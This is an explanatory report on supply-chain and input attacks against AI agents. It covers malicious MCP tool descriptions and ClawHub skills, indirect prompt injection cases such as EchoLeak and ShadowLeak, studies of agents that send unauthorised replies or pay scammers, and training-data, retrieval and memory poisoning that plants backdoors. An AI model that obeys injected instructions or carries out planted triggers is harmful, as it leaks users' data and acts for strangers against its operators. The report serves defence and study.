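The security company Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" in *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) for a change to a tool's description after approval. Its researchers then demonstrated one in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025). They connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and an untrusted one that they controlled.

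The untrusted server offered a harmless tool, which the user approved. When the server next started, it supplied a new description with hidden instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The software running the agent did not ask the user to approve the change. When the agent next sent a message, it followed those instructions and sent the user's chat history to a number chosen by the researchers. The user had to confirm the message, but the confirmation window did not show all of it. The attack worked without the agent calling the malicious tool, because the agent had read the tool's description.

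This was a demonstration with no victims. Invariant Labs showed that the attack could work in the software of the time but gave no success rate.

A review of the tool before approval would have found nothing wrong. Invariant Labs recommends pinning the version of each server and its tools, and using a hash to check that a description has not changed. An operator can store the hash at approval and, if the description no longer matches, block the tool until someone has reviewed the new text. Running the untrusted server in isolation would not have helped, because the attack worked through text the agent read.

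The hash is also limited because it covers only the description. A server on the supplier's machines can change what it does while the description stays the same. The operator can reduce the possible damage by keeping untrusted tools away from any agent that handles private messages.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Its users can add skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Skills are mostly written instructions for doing a task. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a higher count from other researchers, who had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. One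 of those accounts had published 677 of them.

Most of the skills in the campaign looked professional but told the user to first install an extra program that stole passwords and other credentials. Many had names close to those of popular tools, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank higher. Publishing a skill required only a file and an account more than a week old. Nobody verified who the publishers were, so users could not tell the twelve accounts from honest newcomers.

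Different checks would have caught different skills. A reviewer who read the instructions before approval could have stopped the main campaign, because a skill for summarising videos should not require an unknown program from another site. Two other skills hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, and it ran during ordinary searches. Staff could have found it by using each skill on an isolated machine and watching the machine's network connections. A supposed weather skill read the agent's credentials file and sent the contents away. An operator could have prevented that by blocking access to the file.

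OpenClaw users had little protection of this last kind. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill had the same authority as the agent, so anyone who installed a malicious skill gave it control of the agent's accounts.

In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a more patient approach, in which attackers cloned skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but that is not a count of victims, and attackers have inflated download numbers in this market before. A review at installation would have missed the later code, so the operator would need to pin the skill's version and review each update.

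### Paperwork and its limits

These cases support the common objection that supplier questionnaires measure paperwork and that the answers soon go out of date. A dishonest supplier can fill in a form as well as an honest one. An annual review would have had little chance of catching postmark-mcp, which turned malicious two days after its release.

An agent skill can have a named owner without anyone having examined it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined 65,175 skills listed on the ClawHub marketplace in June 2026. ClawHub named an owner for 99.82% of them, but 77.86% had no stars or comments from users. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of using sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or reaching the network.

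Defenders of assessments can reply that an operator should combine them with pinned versions, continuous checks and limited permissions. Pinning both a product and its dependencies stops a supplier from changing the product unnoticed. But pinning also preserves old flaws, such as the vulnerabilities in the abandoned servers Zorz described, so someone has to watch for security fixes and test them before updating.

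Continuous checks can catch changes between reviews, but automated scanners miss a lot. The three scanners on ClawHub disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged. Xiong and Zhang then had two experienced reviewers label 180 skills, sampled from a pool of 276, without seeing the scanners' results. After the results were weighted to represent the pool, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures do not measure how much malware the scanners missed, because the reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, including poor safeguards. Still, an operator should not treat a clean scan as approval.

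Limiting permissions is the strongest response, because it reduces the damage even when nobody detects the attack. It works less well when a product needs the permission it abuses. For example, postmark-mcp is an email tool that has to send email, so it could steal messages without requesting any unusual permissions. Limits on tool calls can also take effect too late. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware before the agent made its first call. An operator therefore has to restrict what the program can do on the computer as well as what the agent can ask it to do.

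Questionnaires and contracts are most useful when the supplier is an identifiable company with a reputation and money to lose. An operator considering a free tool from a stranger should rely mainly on its own tests and limits, or not use the tool.

### The company-risk feed

The manufacturer can apply the same procedure to the data firm that supplies its company-risk feed. The inventory entry lists the firm, the version of its interface, the purchasing manager in charge and the agent's use of the ratings to screen new vendors. Staff confirm the firm's identity in the public company register and check that its replies are signed with the key published on its official website.

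They then ask about the gaps in the record for Norvik Bearings. Suppose the firm replies that it collects insolvency filings from national registries every night and uses a language model to summarise news reports for its analysts. The manufacturer now knows part of the method, but also that the summaries may contain mistakes that were not in the articles. It asks for the registry reference and date behind each rating, and for links to the articles.

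To test the feed, staff pick 30 firms at random from the register's list of newly insolvent firms and look up each one. They add 30 sound firms, including some whose names closely resemble those of insolvent ones. A perfect score would be only limited evidence that the feed is reliable. If the feed misses a fraction *p* of insolvencies, its chance of getting all 30 insolvent firms right is (1 − *p*)^30. A feed that misses one in ten would do so about 4% of the time, and one that misses one in fifty about 55%. Staff also record how many days each rating took to change after the filing, because if a rating changes three weeks late, the agent could order from a failed firm in the meantime.

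In the contract, the manufacturer asks for registry references, 30 days' notice of changes to the scoring method, a report within 24 hours when the firm discovers false ratings, and a right to audit. If the firm accepts everything except the audit and the links to news articles, the manufacturer can still use the feed in a more limited way. A bad rating pauses an order until an employee has looked into it, but a good rating is never enough to approve a vendor. A false alarm then delays an order, and a fraudster with a good rating still needs a person's approval.

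The manufacturer lets the agent send the feed only a registration number, so the data firm does not learn prices or order sizes. Staff repeat the 60 lookups with newly chosen firms every six months and after any change to the scoring method, because the data firm could change its ratings without changing their format. Staff also record the missing news sources as a provenance gap.

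## Prompt injection: when data is obeyed as an instruction

A supplier that passes every check can still deliver text written by strangers, and an agent may obey an instruction in that text as if its operator had written it. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent, for example in a chat window.

People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which someone, usually the model's own user, gets the model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it. An injection need not break any safety rule. For example, paying an invoice is ordinary work for a purchasing agent, and the harm depends on who asked for the payment. The terms overlap in practice. Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* lists "jailbreak methods" among the ways attackers word an indirect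 injection.

False information is different again, because it contains no instruction. The purchasing agent could meet all four:

| Case | What the agent reads | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An employee's request for a forged invoice, presented as fiction | The model breaks its developer's safety rules for its own user |
| Direct injection | A chat message in which a vendor tells the agent that its spending limit no longer applies | The agent drops a rule its operator set |
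| Indirect injection | A line in a vendor's PDF telling the agent to forward all quotations to an outside address | The agent carries out a stranger's order |
| False information | A web page with the wrong price for bearings | The agent overpays while doing what the employee asked |

Some attacks fall between the last two rows. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent trusts and acts on an attacker's data, even though the data contains no command. The researchers used this method to make browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where an attacker wanted, and to make coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI run an attacker's code. They class it as indirect injection, but a defence that looks only for commands in data would miss it.

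### Origins of the idea

According to David C, the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Developers were combining their own instructions with untrusted text in a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. David C links to two early accounts, one a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison from 12 September 2022 and the other by the security company Preamble about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

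*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then described indirect injection attacks against real applications built on language models. The attacker no longer needed access to the application, only a way to put text where the application would read it.

### Why a model follows embedded instructions

Developers train a language model on many examples in which a helpful response follows a request, so a request anywhere in the text can make the model likely to comply. The model learns the intended ranking of system prompt, user messages and tool results only as a tendency, which the right wording or layout can overcome.

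*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an example from tests of an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One email claimed that the user had already authorised the assistant to reply. The model recognised that the claim came from an outsider and flagged the email as a prompt injection. The attacker then revised the email, putting the claim inside what looked like an earlier message from the user. This time the model described the claim as something the user had "explicitly stated" and sent the reply. Anyone can type a fake earlier message at the bottom of an email, and the model had no record of who had written it.

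### The comparison with SQL injection

In SQL injection, an attacker enters a command in the database language SQL where a program expects data, such as in the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Many security specialists see prompt injection as the same problem and expect a similar fix.

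David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because nothing in a language model enforces a separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to put instructions ahead of data, mark which text is data or try to detect attacks, but all three methods impose a distinction that the model does not have. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

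David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Operators should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsider using a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

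The timing of SQL injection attacks is also a warning. Security researchers first described them in the 1990s, but they peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Organisations are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt later.

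One objection is that David C's argument applies to current models, and that developers might one day build a model with separate channels for instructions and data. Separate channels would help with many attacks, but they would not resolve every case, because an agent sometimes has to act on a request in an email, whereas a database never has to treat a customer's name as a command.

### EchoLeak

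Microsoft 365 Copilot is a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. In 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, found that an outsider could steal some of that content by sending an email containing a prompt injection. The team named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material and followed the instructions in the email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers' attack made Copilot retrieve data from outside the email and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe. The employee did not have to click anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that an attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context, meaning the text available to the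 model at the time.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". The sender had no right to see the company's files, but used the email to direct a model that had access to them. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot follows strict permission rules. Those rules could not help much here, because Copilot was following the sender's instructions with an employee's permissions.

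Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The patch dealt with this flaw, but the same combination exists in other products. Willison (2025) calls it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address and visit it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring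 its own computers and network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### Attacks in the wild

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were researchers' demonstrations. To find out what injections other people were planting in web pages, Google searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Software looked for common injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match, and staff reviewed the results. Most of the matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files.

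Unit 42 examined pages that its parent company's security products had detected. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). One page advertising military-style glasses contained 24 injection attempts meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve a scam advertisement. In 37.8% of cases the attackers left the text in plain view, so removing hidden text would not have stopped those attacks.

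Google and Unit 42 interpret such findings differently. Unit 42 says attackers are actively using indirect injection, and it rates any attempt to delete data as critical. Google found similar commands but thought that most came from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks, and that they were unlikely to work. Unit 42 graded attacks by the attackers' intent because it had little information about which ones succeeded, so its percentages don't measure how much harm the attacks caused.

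Attempts seem to be increasing. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gave no absolute numbers, and its search missed most social media and injections with unfamiliar wording. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses.

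Check Point Research also reported that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly stable. It considers long prompts more typical of indirect injection, but length is only a proxy. Agents were also reading more outside text during this period, which gave detectors more chances to find attacks and to raise false alarms.

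There is less evidence about whether planted text works. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled an advertisement checker in actual use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a website with fake documentation for a programming library. Hidden text instructed agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had no spending limit and was told to work independently, so the test measured the attacker's best case.

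The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the website requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. A second website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models judged the fake site genuine in at least one version of the test, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Giving an agent a trusted reference for comparison may therefore protect it against some of these attacks.

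At least one website appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's published lists, so the companies' evidence can overlap. All three security companies also sell protection against these attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw shared templates that suggested organised tools. Web scans do not cover private emails or internal documents, the channels that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used, so they cannot show how often companies are attacked.

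### When a user asks an agent to follow an email

Some instructions in data are legitimate. Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent, "Norvik Bearings has emailed its steps for new customers. Please follow them." The email asks for a completed form and the manufacturer's tax number. Further down, it asks for the prices other vendors have quoted.

The agent must follow some of the email's instructions to do the task, but following all of them would give away confidential prices. The employee authorised the first two steps and almost certainly not the third, but never said where the limit was, so the agent has to infer it from the task.

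Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested several versions of this problem, starting with 4,200 pairs of business emails that they generated. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or said that a reply would be fine. When the user had authorised replies, the open model Llama 3.3 70B correctly sent one more than 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the others. The false claim made little difference because the model often failed to detect that nobody had asked it to reply. A version trained to resist injections replied even more often.

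A second test used 300 scenarios in which a user delegated one type of task and the sender later asked for something outside it. Three leading models carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of these unauthorised requests when they had seen no earlier requests. After the models had seen the sender make legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. A history of ordinary requests can help an agent recognise an unusual one, although a patient attacker could also shape that history.

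In the third test, a colleague's email, much like Norvik's list, combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the researchers added a statement from the user that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The employee could reduce the risk in the same way by telling the agent to send Norvik only the form and the tax number.

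### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Google already treats indirect injection as a lasting problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not something you "solve" before moving on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a general reason for this. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. They extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions, and their argument runs as follows:

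1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, including who requested it and on what authority.
2. An attacker can invent a context in which a harmful action would be appropriate.
3. The agent cannot verify every claim about the context before it decides.
4. Some attacks will therefore look exactly like legitimate requests.

An agent has to treat identical-looking requests alike. Suppose it pays with probability *p* whenever it sees a particular email and the results of particular checks. It then makes the wrong choice with probability *p* if the email is forged and 1 − *p* if it is genuine. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. For example, an agent that always pays never blocks a genuine request of this kind, but it also pays every forged one.

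If forgeries are rare, an agent that always pays will still be right most of the time overall, though one mistake could be very expensive. A human clerk with the same email and the same checks would face the same limit.

An operator might challenge the first premise with fixed rules that ignore context. For example, the manufacturer could forbid payments to any account not on file. This rule stops the forgery, but it also blocks a vendor that really has changed banks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict this trade-off. Many companies would gladly accept it for payments, but it would be harder to accept for every email.

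Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have experimental evidence for the second premise. They had one model write emails to persuade an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a reply that the user had not authorised. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its first attempt worked in 61.4% of cases. The most successful emails also worked on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

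These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the assistant's system prompt, had up to 45 attempts per scenario and got feedback after each one. The system prompt also told the assistant to send appropriate emails without asking the user first. An outside attacker would usually know less, and a company could require the user to confirm each email before the assistant sends it.

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because operators can add checks. A signature can confirm who sent a message, a company register can confirm an account holder, and the agent can ask its user. If a reliable check distinguishes the genuine request from the forgery, the agent no longer has to treat them alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but reply that each check covers only some claims and attackers can invent others. An operator could answer that it needs to verify only the claims that a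 dangerous action depends on. Doing so is practical for payments to a new bank account, but much less practical for an agent that handles whatever arrives in an inbox.

The fourth premise does not hold everywhere. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable requests exist in every deployment. An agent with a narrow task and fully verified inputs might never face any. The two researchers expect, but do not prove, that the problem will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

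### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a narrower result about wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how far it leads the model from safe behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold *τ*. The wrapper turns *x* into *D*(*x*), and ideally it would have three properties:

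- **Continuity:** similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** the wrapper leaves safe prompts alone, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < *τ*.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for all *x*.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three if both safe and unsafe prompts exist and the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

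For example, suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each number is its own score, and that only those below a threshold of 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because a continuous wrapper cannot jump at 0.5, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. The general proof is similar. A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave at least one prompt on the edge of the safe region unchanged.

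A prompt exactly on the edge may do no harm. To show that clearly unsafe prompts can get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the danger score rises more steeply beyond the edge than the wrapper can compensate for. They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by sorting prompts into 82 groups. The theorem predicted that three groups would remain unsafe after a particular wrapper altered them, and all three did. This is weak confirmation because 68 of the 82 groups remained unsafe, so three groups chosen at random would all have been unsafe about 57% of the time.

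Each condition can also be avoided. Many real filters are not continuous, because they block a prompt once a classifier's score passes some limit. In the number example, a wrapper that replaced every number from 0.5 upwards with 0 would be complete and leave safe prompts unchanged. In practice, it is hard to know exactly where the unsafe prompts begin. An operator can also give up some utility by letting the wrapper alter safe prompts, although a wrapper that turned every prompt into the same harmless one would be useless.

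The assumption of connectedness is questionable too, since real prompts consist of separate tokens with nothing in between. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a drawback for an operator who wants to replace attacks with something harmless, provided the software logs the original prompt first.

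Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's agent fails because it lacks information, whereas Bhatt and colleagues' trilemma applies even to a wrapper that knows every prompt's score. Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover better training, new model architectures, output filters or human review. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem does cover a better-trained agent if it still cannot tell a genuine request from a forgery, but it does not cover an agent whose checks can tell the two apart.

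Despite both results, an operator can limit what a deceived agent can do. If the manufacturer's payment software rejects any bank account that staff have not confirmed by phone, an agent deceived by a forged email may still be unable to pay the forger.

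## Data poisoning: corrupting what is stored or learned

A forged email has to deceive an agent when the agent reads it, but poisoned data can sit in a training set, a retrieval store or an agent's memory until a later task. These three targets differ in who can write to them and how long the damage lasts.

| Target | Who can write to it | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on pages that developers collect, and anyone who supplies a dataset | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
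| Retrieval store | Staff, the outside authors of documents that staff add, and the owners of any web pages that software copies in | Until someone removes the document |
| Memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Until someone deletes the note or it expires |

Poisoned training data can affect every operator that uses the model, whereas a poisoned note usually affects one agent or one user.

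### Honest errors and saved injections

Poisoning is deliberate, unlike an honest error. A clerk who mistypes a bank account number and a fraudster who plants one can leave identical entries, and the purchasing agent would pay the wrong account either way. But honest errors are scattered, while an attacker can plant many items that all lead the agent to the same mistake. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that large models tolerate a lot of random noise, yet a tiny amount of deliberately chosen data can make them fail in a specific way. If several errors in a dataset all favour one vendor, staff should investigate.

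Poisoned data can simply be a false statement, but poisoning overlaps with prompt injection when an injected instruction tells the agent to save something. Suppose a PDF from Norvik Bearings contains hidden text that makes the purchasing agent note that staff want all urgent orders to go to Norvik. Three months later, the agent reads its own note and places an urgent order with Norvik. A filter on incoming documents can't catch the instruction at that point, because the PDF is no longer part of the task. The operator therefore has to check what the agent writes to memory as well as what it reads.

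### The 250-document study

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can therefore run the usual tests and find nothing wrong.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. To test that assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Half of them were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The rest, which were all of the two smallest sizes, were trained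 on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is a harmless behaviour. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded. At the end of training, the increase was more than 200 for models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

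Smaller experiments had similar results. The researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset, rather than the number of documents, since someone who can guarantee the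 inclusion of one web page can make that page longer.

### Why a fixed number matters

If an attacker must control a share *r* of a dataset of *D* tokens, and each poisoned document contains *L* tokens, the attacker needs *N* = *rD*/*L* documents. That number grows in proportion to the dataset. The documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. The table compares a share of 0.1%, used in earlier research, with a fixed count of 250 documents.

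| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 500 billion (hypothetical) | 10 trillion | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents, large models are protected by their size, because few attackers could get millions of documents into a dataset. If it depends on the number, an attacker needs no more documents for a larger dataset and has more places to plant them. The 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor from a training set that was 99.9998% clean. The last row goes far beyond anything Souly and colleagues tested.

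The poisoned share of the training data still matters for other kinds of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as that share, *ε*, grew. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore needs more poison for a larger dataset, though planting a single hidden behaviour may not require more.

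### Backdoors that make an agent act

A backdoor in an agent could do more damage than gibberish output. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

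The more effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user at that company might type without help from the attacker. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts, the mid-sized one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. A rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, triggered the command for 10.5% of prompts on the largest agent.

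Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. By that measure, a prompt that works in only 8% of attempts has about a 93% chance of counting as a success, so the chance of harm on any one occasion may be much lower than the reported success rate. But an agent that encounters the same file path every day gives the attacker many attempts.

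The most effective poison described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached a success rate of only 3.2%, even though they looked more like what the agent would later see. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests, and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

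These results show that a backdoor can survive post-training, which the 2025 study had left open, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough to create a dangerous backdoor. The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 of these documents, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, a figure that comes from a single training run with the rare string. Those 2,500 documents contain slightly more text than the 250 longer ones in the earlier study. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

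### Why a link is not provenance

In these experiments, the researchers themselves poisoned the training data. Carlini and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether an outsider could do it. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The list stays the same, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new images.

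Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. In a simulation, 1,000 poisoned images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains that ten datasets linked to, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used this method and found none.

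The second attack by Carlini and colleagues used timed edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular article and edit that article just before. The false text then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure in practice.

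In both attacks the dataset's links are correct. A link records where the curator found something, but the content and the owner can change. To show what the curator saw, a provenance record also needs the date of collection and a hash of the content.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, which let attackers write on pages they don't own. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed a developer's language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page will get it into the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, about 6,500 of which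 would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they posted nothing on real websites, where spam controls could stop many of the comments.

They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor they had planted. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so a developer can't use either result to predict whether post-training will remove an unknown poison.

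### Poison from a dataset's supplier

A stranger on the web can usually contribute only a tiny part of a model's training data, but the supplier of a fine-tuning dataset may control the entire dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted one model to strongly favor a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while writing concise answers to general questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, but other models trained on them still acquired the preference.

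After this training, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers when asked for a favourite in a relevant category. The researchers gave another model a full description of the attack and had it remove suspicious examples before training, which lowered the rate only to 64%. Having a model paraphrase every answer lowered it to 60%. None of the 11 defences they tested on the data reliably stopped the attack.

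In this case, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number, since 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The attack therefore suits a dishonest supplier better than a stranger who can slip in a few documents. An operator that buys fine-tuning data has to investigate who produced it and with which model, because reading samples may reveal nothing.

### Retrieval stores

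A retrieval store can hold millions of documents, but the model receives only the few passages that the software ranks as most relevant to the question. Documents that aren't retrieved do not weaken the effect of a planted passage that ranks near the top. The attack works only if the planted passage is retrieved and leads the model to the attacker's answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes tests in which the attacker chose questions in advance and added five texts for each to a store of millions. The attack had high success rates on several datasets and models, whether or not the attacker knew the retrieval system's internals. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that used only one text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks.

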